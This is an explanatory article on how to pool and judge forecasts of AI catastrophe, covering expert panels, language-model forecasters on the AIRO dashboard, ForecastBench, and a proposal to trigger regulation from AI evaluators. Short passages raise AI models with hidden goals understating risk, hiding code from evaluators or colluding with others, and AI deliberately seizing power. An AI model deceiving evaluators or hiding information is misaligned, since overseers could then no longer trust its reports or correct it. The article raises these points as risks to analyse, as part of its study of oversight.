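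With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below the 5th percentile, nine between that and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above it. Let sⱼ be the share of true values that actually fell in each of the four ranges and pⱼ the expected shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The model calculates

2N Σⱼ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

where N is the number of questions, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. An expert whose true values fell 2, 8, 8 and 2 times in the four ranges scores about 0.62. One whose ranges were too narrow, with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.00014.

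The model then multiplies each expert's calibration score by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. It gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. Finally, it takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions. In this example, narrow ranges can't make up for the overconfident expert's calibration score, which is more than 4,000 times lower.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies, holding back some test questions to check the result. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them. Most of these studies concerned measurable quantities, for which good test questions exist.

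Performance weights, which give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, have the same weakness for AI catastrophe as short-run proxy questions, because accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to forecasts of extinction. They could also make the combined estimate noisier, since two or three people often get most of the weight. Test questions seem more useful here for identifying panel members who can't express uncertainty in numbers than for setting weights.

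### What the XPT and Samotsvety did

The XPT published medians, which suit its data because some of the answers were very odd. Participants recalled colleagues who gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, and one who forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Seven of the 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly zero.

Other rules would have changed the headline a great deal. Among all participants who gave a figure above zero, superforecasters and experts together, the forecasts of extinction from AI correspond to these constant yearly risks from 2023 to 2100:

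| Rule | Risk per year | Equivalent over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1% |
| Mean | 0.12% | 9% |

The mean of the original forecasts would be somewhat below 9%, because averaging yearly rates gives extra weight to the highest forecasts. The choice of rule for combining forecasts can still make a bigger difference than the eightfold gap between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

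Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest of its 11 forecasts of an AI takeover and combined the other nine using the geometric mean of odds. Dropping them guards against the main weakness of that method, its sensitivity to one extreme answer. The dropped forecasts were 3% and 91.5%, and including them would raise the published 25% only to about 27%.

### The mean and decisions

Deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe usually requires knowing the expected loss, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a government could eliminate the risk at a cost equal to 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy. The spending would be worthwhile if the government used the mean forecast of 12.8%, but not if it used the median of 3%.

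If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct figure, and the geometric mean can be badly misleading. Suppose one surveyor puts the chance of a house collapsing tonight at 50% and another puts it at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about one in three million, but nobody should sleep there without finding out why the first surveyor's estimate is so high.

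This argument's weakness is that it assumes every forecaster is equally likely to be right. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, and anyone who acted on it would lose a lot of money on tickets.

Another commenter replied with a case where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimates on the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19 contains it, and says 1 in 10. Both cases have the same ten numbers, so no pooling rule could give the right answer in both.

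A team can at least check how much its mean depends on one person. In the example, removing the 50% forecast lowers the mean from 12.8% to 3.5%, which changes the government's decision. The organisers should then read that forecaster's reasons closely and ask whether the person understood the question. They also need to consider motive, because one member of a panel of five who wants a more alarming result can raise the mean by up to 20 percentage points by answering 100%.

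For a general report, the median is the better headline figure, because a few careless or strategic answers can't move it far. The report should give the mean beside it for readers who have to weigh costs against risk. The organisers should choose both measures before they see the forecasts.

### Showing the spread

Many reports give a confidence interval around the median, and readers easily mistake it for the range of opinion. Suppose 500 people took part, with 100 giving each of the five answers in the example. Both ends of the 95% confidence interval for the median would be 3%, although a fifth of the panel said 50% and another fifth said 0.1%. The interval estimates how much the median would change with a new sample of similar people, so it shrinks as the panel grows, even if people disagree just as much.

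In the XPT, the superforecasters' interval for total extinction risk had an upper end only about twice the lower. A commenter under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* found this surprisingly narrow, and others explained that the interval was for the group's median and left out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Rounding probably narrowed it further, since many people choose the same few numbers near the middle. Individual forecasts of extinction from AI varied widely. Excluding zeros, the 5th percentile among all participants was about one in a million and the 95th was about 37%.

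A useful summary gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the number of forecasters and how many of them answered zero. For a small panel, listing every forecast without names is simpler. A chart needs a logarithmic scale, because on a linear one 0.1% and 0.0001% both look like zero. The organisers can also ask each person how far their forecast might move after another month of study, to learn how firmly they hold their view.

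### Combining conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts cause a further problem, because the medians of related questions may be inconsistent with one another. Let A be a treaty and C a catastrophe, and suppose three people answer as follows.

| Person | P(A) | P(C given A) | P(C given not A) | Their own total, P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 40% | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Second | 20% | 5% | 4% | 4.2% |
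| Third | 80% | 10% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 2% | 4.2% |

Each person's answers are consistent with one another, but putting the median answers into the law of total probability gives 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%, while the median of the three totals is 4.2%. Nobody on the panel gave all three median answers, which come from two different people. Means have the same problem. The mean answers imply a total of 8.0%, but the mean of the three totals is 5.6%.

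The remedy is to calculate each quantity for each person, then combine the results. This applies to the total and to the difference or ratio between a person's two conditional forecasts.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change forecasts of extinction from AI. They measured how informative each event was for each forecaster and then averaged the scores. For a diagram, however, they multiplied the expert group's average extinction forecast of 17% by the average relative change. Scores calculated from the diagram's probabilities don't match the averaged scores. In a footnote, they warn that group averages "sometimes tell a quite different story".

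The researchers also checked each person's answers for consistency before pooling, which would have hidden any errors. Someone who gives the event a 50% chance, and extinction a 20% chance if it happens, can't consistently put the overall chance of extinction below 10%. The researchers asked people to revise such answers during the survey, and followed up with anyone whose answers were still inconsistent at the end.

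Some readers will want a single set of consistent numbers. To produce one, a team can first average each person's probability that both the treaty and the catastrophe happen. In the example, these probabilities are 4%, 1% and 8%, and their mean is 4.3%. Dividing this by the mean probability of a treaty, 36.7%, gives an 11.8% risk with a treaty. The same steps give a 1.9% risk without one, and the two figures combine to the correct mean total risk of 5.6%.

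The 11.8% is well below the simple mean of the three forecasts with a treaty, 18.3%, because this method gives more weight to people who consider a treaty likely. The third person counts eight times as much as the first. This weighting is right if one of the three is right about the world, since a signed treaty would be evidence for whoever expected it. But the first person may be the panel's best judge of what a treaty would do, and get little weight only because they are pessimistic about diplomacy. A team that wants everyone's view of the treaty to count equally should publish the median of the forecasts that assume a treaty, and warn readers not to use it to recalculate the total.

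## Using language models as forecasters

Human panels take weeks to answer and can handle only a limited number of questions. A *large language model*, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can research a question and give a probability without human help. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts of catastrophic risk that come entirely from such models.

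### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard, on 11 September. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. Only one model from each family can be included. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

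The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from language models every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the submitted probabilities.

The main questions are about an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, over periods from six months to 2100. AIRO also tracks the chance that AI leaves humanity disempowered, and the harm from smaller AI-related incidents such as epidemics and cyberattacks. These harms can reach a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage. For example, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so the chance of reaching it is not the same as the chance of 100,000 deaths.

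The table compares AIRO's launch forecasts with the medians from LEAP's experts a few months earlier.

| Event | Forecasters | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | LEAP experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | LEAP experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

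The models gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 that were two to three times as high as those of LEAP's experts. Their forecasts were much closer to those of the XPT's AI experts, who in 2022 gave 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the XPT's results are online and the models can search for them. Each model lists its sources, which could help to show whether it used those results.

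The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two average 6% and neither is above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was well below them. A dashboard that used only Opus 5 would have shown a slightly lower risk than LEAP's experts forecast.

AIRO also collects conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest score any AI model will have on the Epoch index in six months, then forecasts the risk if progress is faster or slower than that. At launch, the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble. This would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

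These conditions describe the speed of progress, and a forecast that assumes slow progress is a poor substitute for one that assumes a treaty. Progress could slow because governments agreed to limit it or because a war cut off the supply of chips, and the risk of catastrophe would presumably be very different in the two cases. The institute says its launch white paper also includes preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, but its project page mentions policy interventions only in general terms and does not name an international agreement.

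### How accurate the models are

The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half of them "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The rest are "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Nobody knows the answers when the models forecast, so the models can't have learned them in training, as Epoch AI points out. ForecastBench scores the forecasts with a version of the Brier score that adjusts for each question's difficulty.

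In October 2025, superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On the early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

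The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to show a difference, but that doesn't prove equal accuracy, especially with few human forecasts to compare. The institute warns that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the human baseline dates from 2024 and grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

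*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects more strongly to the old baseline. It argues that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating account for much of their accuracy. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts.

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the superforecasters saw it too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by repeating this price. On the benchmark's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 50.

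| Forecaster, market questions | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| The institute's own basic model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the market price would have. Without the price, the basic models did little better than always forecasting 50%. Human extinction has no well-informed market price, so the last row may be a better guide to how models would do on that question. It probably understates how well AIRO would do, though, because the basic runs lacked the tools that AIRO's models use to research a question.

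A Metaculus tournament avoids the problem of the old baseline because people and AI forecasting bots answer the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pro Forecasters beat the best bots by about 20 points per question. Wilson reports that by summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. The two tests are good evidence that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions.

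That result may not apply to forecasts of catastrophe under a treaty, for several reasons. The systems that reached parity are mostly specialised. Cassi's, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, filters the search results and combines the forecasts of several models. AIRO uses general-purpose models and picks them for overall ability, without testing their forecasting separately. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that such models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

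Conditional questions are a bigger concern. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition is. In November, experts at the institute thought models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new benchmark. They are also testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

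AI forecasters, like people, have also regularly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. If the models are also underestimating progress over the next few years, AIRO's own conditional forecasts imply that its headline risk estimate is too low.

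The Brier score hardly differs between very small probabilities, so a model's probabilities for every rare disaster could be off by a factor of ten without the model losing its place on ForecastBench's leaderboard.

### What automation adds

According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A language model can answer hundreds of questions in a session, so researchers can cover more dates, more levels of harm and many more conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether China signs a treaty or whether inspectors can enter data centres, have 1,024 possible combinations, which is more than any human panel would work through.

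Models are also useful for testing a question's wording. A team can change one phrase and ask again in a fresh session, whereas a person would remember the first version. The team should ask each version several times, because a model's answers vary. Kauk asked each of 241 models the AI Impacts question five times at every setting and found that a single answer was a fairly unreliable measure of a model's position, but that the average of five was much better.

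Weekly forecasts can reflect news that a yearly survey would miss, but they can also change when the risk hasn't. When a new model enters AIRO's top four, it replaces one of the forecasters, which may shift the median. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of the shift came from the replacement.

### Shared errors and borrowed numbers

Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out, which they can't do if everyone makes the same mistake. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the mean of their forecasts is only as reliable as the mean of

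n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured this correlation for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. It averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At that correlation, four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.3. Four people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.5.

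The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Some correlation is unavoidable on yes-or-no questions, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and the three models are old and could not search the web. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models share errors, and that the overlap is greater for more accurate models and for models from the same developer.

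AIRO makes both problems worse by selecting the most capable models, which also allowed two companies to supply all four. Adding models from other developers should help a little if they are good. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the Pros than the ten best bots did.

Models may also agree because they have read the same human forecasts. In Kauk's study, the median model gave a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. For AI researchers, the same range ran from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or other forecasters. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones, which could mean that they understand the risk better or that more of them have seen the same published numbers. (The question had no deadline, so the 10% is not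 comparable with AIRO's figures.)

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Simple copying does not explain this trend so well, although Kauk cautions that price is an imperfect measure of ability.

If AIRO's models do rely on published forecasts, someone who sees AIRO agree with an expert survey may be counting the same opinions twice. The institute could run each model again with all pages about AI risk forecasts blocked from its searches. The model would still have what it learned in training, but a large change in its answer would show that the searches mattered.

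These models are also forecasting a danger from systems like themselves. Developers train models in how to talk about AI risk, and that training may affect their forecasts. A model with hidden goals would have a reason to give a low estimate of the risk. ForecastBench can't detect this, because a model could answer honestly about share prices but not about whether people should shut it down.

### Using model forecasts to trigger regulation

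Abaluck proposed in June 2026 that governments act on such forecasts. A public agency or an outside body working for it would build forecasting models called *evaluators* and give them read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months. If the risk passed a set level, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing the development of more advanced models.

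Many existing proposals call for a response only after a model has demonstrated a dangerous ability, which may be too late. Evaluators with inside access could in principle predict the danger earlier, using information that superforecasters and public markets don't have.

The forecasts would assume that the company carries on with its current plans. Otherwise, an evaluator that expected regulators to stop a dangerous project would report a low risk, which would give regulators no reason to stop it. Forecasts made this way could also be used to end a pause, allowing work to resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period and people had carried out a safety audit.

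Abaluck says that the evaluators must first pass several tests:

- They should beat public forecasts of things that inside knowledge ought to help with, such as release dates and the test results of unreleased models.
- They should correctly forecast events on the way to a catastrophe, such as biosecurity failures that stop short of disaster. Another example is how much models can speed up AI training. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, while a skilled person managed a factor of four.
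- On both kinds of question, they should also beat superforecasters or prediction markets.

These tests are sensible and would produce results within months, but like other short-run proxy questions, they would be weak evidence of accuracy in forecasting catastrophes.

Companies or models might hide information from the evaluators. The proposal includes heavy penalties for companies and regular audits of what the evaluators receive. To make collusion harder, the agency would use models from several sources and not tell the companies which ones. Abaluck accepts that probably no one could entirely prevent models from concealing code.

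The proposal doesn't specify how high the risk should be before regulators act. Abaluck says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action. AIRO's launch forecast for an AI catastrophe within a year, a broader event than extinction, was a thousand times lower. Christiano's forecast of a takeover in the coming year was close to 10%. If the threshold were between those two forecasts, whether regulators acted would depend almost entirely on which forecaster they trusted.

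Abaluck also admits that the forecasts "do not reveal the right action". Suppose the evaluators give a 3% chance of a biological disaster if a company releases its next model as planned. The regulator would have a strong reason to intervene, but could do so by delaying the release, making the company screen its users or restricting the model's knowledge of viruses. Choosing between these policies requires a separate forecast for each, and those forecasts would depend heavily on the details of the rules.

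## Checking how far the estimates can be trusted

The closest available check on a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100, whose outcome is still unknown, is how well the same people have done on questions that already have answers. The XPT is useful for this because its participants forecast both human extinction and AI test scores in the same few months of 2022.

### The XPT's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant,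 or about the 3rd percentile.

The two groups differed in accuracy on AI, though. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
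| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 0.003% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent. But all four happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they are closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by somewhere between two and four to one.

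The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect fast progress, and AI happened to be the field that progressed quickly.

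If superforecasters had expected faster AI progress, they would presumably have given a higher risk of extinction, though perhaps not much higher. In the survey after the tournament, their median estimate was 1% even when they assumed that AI could replace most human labour by 2070, while AI experts gave 2% without that assumption.

Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasts of long-term risk, as the section on rewards described. Worried and unworried participants made similar short-run forecasts, so the results revealed little about which group was right about long-term risk. Some of the questions that resolve in 2030 may be more informative. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, though the answer will depend on his opinion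 alone.

### LEAP's early misses and its revisions

LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI in the short run. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI model would get on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This miss rests on only a handful of problems, though. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three of them.

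A forecast from spring 2026 followed the same pattern. Panellists predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a starting point of 1.5 hours and a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By May, AI had already made more than four-fifths of the progress that experts expected by December.

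In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first full report on LEAP, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, reports that they gave a 20% chance for 2030. AI had solved one by November 2026. Events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time, so this alone would not show that the panel was wrong, but the run of misses in the same direction suggests a bias.

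Not every group has this bias. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted AI test scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of computer use and by 20 on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but close on the rest. They had an easier task than the XPT's participants because they were forecasting only a year ahead. Alexander reports that some experts disagree that forecasters have a special problem with AI.

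Comparing a panel's forecasts over time is another check, and it can be done before the outcome is known. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how AI would rank by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

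A person who expects to raise their forecast next year should raise it now. Over many rounds, a good forecaster's revisions should therefore average out to about zero. One upward revision may reflect real news, but several in a row would suggest that the panel reacts too slowly. The averages also hide large individual changes. In nine months, about a quarter of the panel moved by more than a full level, which is the distance between credit cards and electricity, with 15% of participants moving up and 11% moving down.

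### Track records and rare events

A forecaster who did well on all these questions might still be wrong about extinction by a factor of ten, and an ordinary track record wouldn't show it. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events. The chance that none of them happens is about 5% if the true rate is 1%, and about 74% if it is 0.1%. If none happened, that would be decent evidence for the lower rate, favouring it by about 15 to 1.

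Ruling out an event rate of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p cases in which no event occurs. If the rate is p, the chance of no events in n cases is (1−p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

| Rate to rule out | Where the figure comes from | Cases needed with no event |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | XPT AI experts, extinction from AI by 2100 | About 100 |
| 0.38% | XPT superforecasters, the same event | About 800 |
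| 0.01% | AIRO's language models, AI catastrophe within a year | About 30,000 |

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) has 38 resolved questions, and most were not about rare events. The cases used to check forecasts also have to be independent. A list of 300 possible bank failures would count as far fewer than 300 independent cases, because a single financial crisis could cause dozens of the failures.

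The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more pessimistic in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability, while G reports 1% whenever it is lower than that, and so exaggerates the rarest risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions under logarithmic scoring, or about a trillion under Brier scoring, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's exaggeration in practice.

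These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. Call G's minimum ε, here 0.01. Under the logarithmic score:

- F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4.
- The standard deviation of the difference between their scores on one question is about ε/2.
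- For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the average advantage must be 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 1.645² × (ε/2)² ÷ (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε² questions, or 108,000.

Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the others contribute nothing. If the organisers ask only about rare events, they need about 1,100 questions, or slightly fewer if they use the Brier score.

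So a team could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks if it were at least as strong as G's. Few people would answer a thousand questions about coups and bridge collapses, but a language model could do it in an afternoon. The team would learn how that forecaster handles ordinary rare events, but would still have to assume that the same habit carries over to forecasts of human extinction.

### The argument against using these numbers in policy

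Narayanan and Kapoor's larger argument starts from the view that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they think an official who restricts AI because of a probability must be able to explain where the number came from, and they see only three possible explanations.

One way to check an estimate is to look at how often similar events have happened. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

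Estimates can also be trusted more when they rest on a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids although no large one has struck in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, and they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has an equivalent model for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

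The only remaining basis for the estimates is personal judgement. In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, and at least a quarter of superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read participants' written reasons and found much the same speculation as in everyday conversation about superintelligent AI. A good record on other questions is not enough to make such a forecast credible, just as nobody would believe an expert election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land this year.

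They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their other reason is weaker. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so they think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of their range. But if a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, their overall probability is the average, about 5%. Reporting that number is honest, even though it is near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale. In a footnote, they concede that such scores reward people for reporting the mean of their range.

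Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader objected that uncertainty also means the risk could be high. If nobody can estimate the danger, a sensible policy should work well in that case too. The essay also asserts that such restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, which is a forecast with no past cases to support it.

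A decision to do nothing also depends on a probability, even if nobody states it, and an unstated probability is harder to dispute. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 0.1% of what the catastrophe would destroy. The safeguard breaks even if the risk is 0.2%, because halving that risk prevents an expected loss of 0.1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is therefore acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, unless it doubts that the safeguard works or objects to it on other grounds.

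Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. Someone who sees AI companies as imposing a danger on everyone else would put the burden on the companies. This disagreement is political, so better forecasting would not settle it.

The essay makes a strong case against any policy that would be right if the risk were 3% but wrong if it were 0.4%, since the XPT's two groups differ by about that much and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Its case is weaker against a policy that makes sense at both figures. Sarma and colleagues at RAND defend a use of forecasts that needs even less precision. They want governments to plan for several AI futures, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is.

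Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, argues that even an accurate estimate can be useless. He retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company had not thought seriously about whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the risk of AI catastrophe was exactly 5% would still not know whether to spend its money on vaccines or on securing data centres.

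Harford is more hopeful about forecasts of smaller disasters, such as those AIRO collects, because people can observe how often these happen and may learn something from them about larger ones. LEAP's forecast of a major AI harm, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, will be an early test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that if such an event happens by 2050, experts see a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031.

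This is the astronomers' method, and it works for asteroids because large impacts are the same kind of event as small ones, with more energy. It may also work for some AI risks. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a major harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Counting such incidents might help predict larger ones, but it would be a poor guide to the chance that AI systems deliberately seize power.

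### Reporting ignorance separately

Someone who has studied a question closely and someone who knows almost nothing about it can both give a probability of 25%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to tell these two cases apart using Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining incomplete evidence.

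Lohn imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The *Belief* that the next roll will show a star is the share of sides known to have one, or 1/6. The *Plausibility* of a star is the share that could have one, or 4/6. A person asked for the probability might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides.

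An expert's view on whether a catastrophe will happen is represented by three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn converts the triplet into a probability with the formula C/(C+N), which leaves ignorance out. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore both give 25%, although the second represents an expert with almost no evidence either way.

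An analyst can then combine two experts' triplets. Suppose one expert says 15% and the other 20%, and the analyst considers each only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and counts the remaining 0.7 as ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

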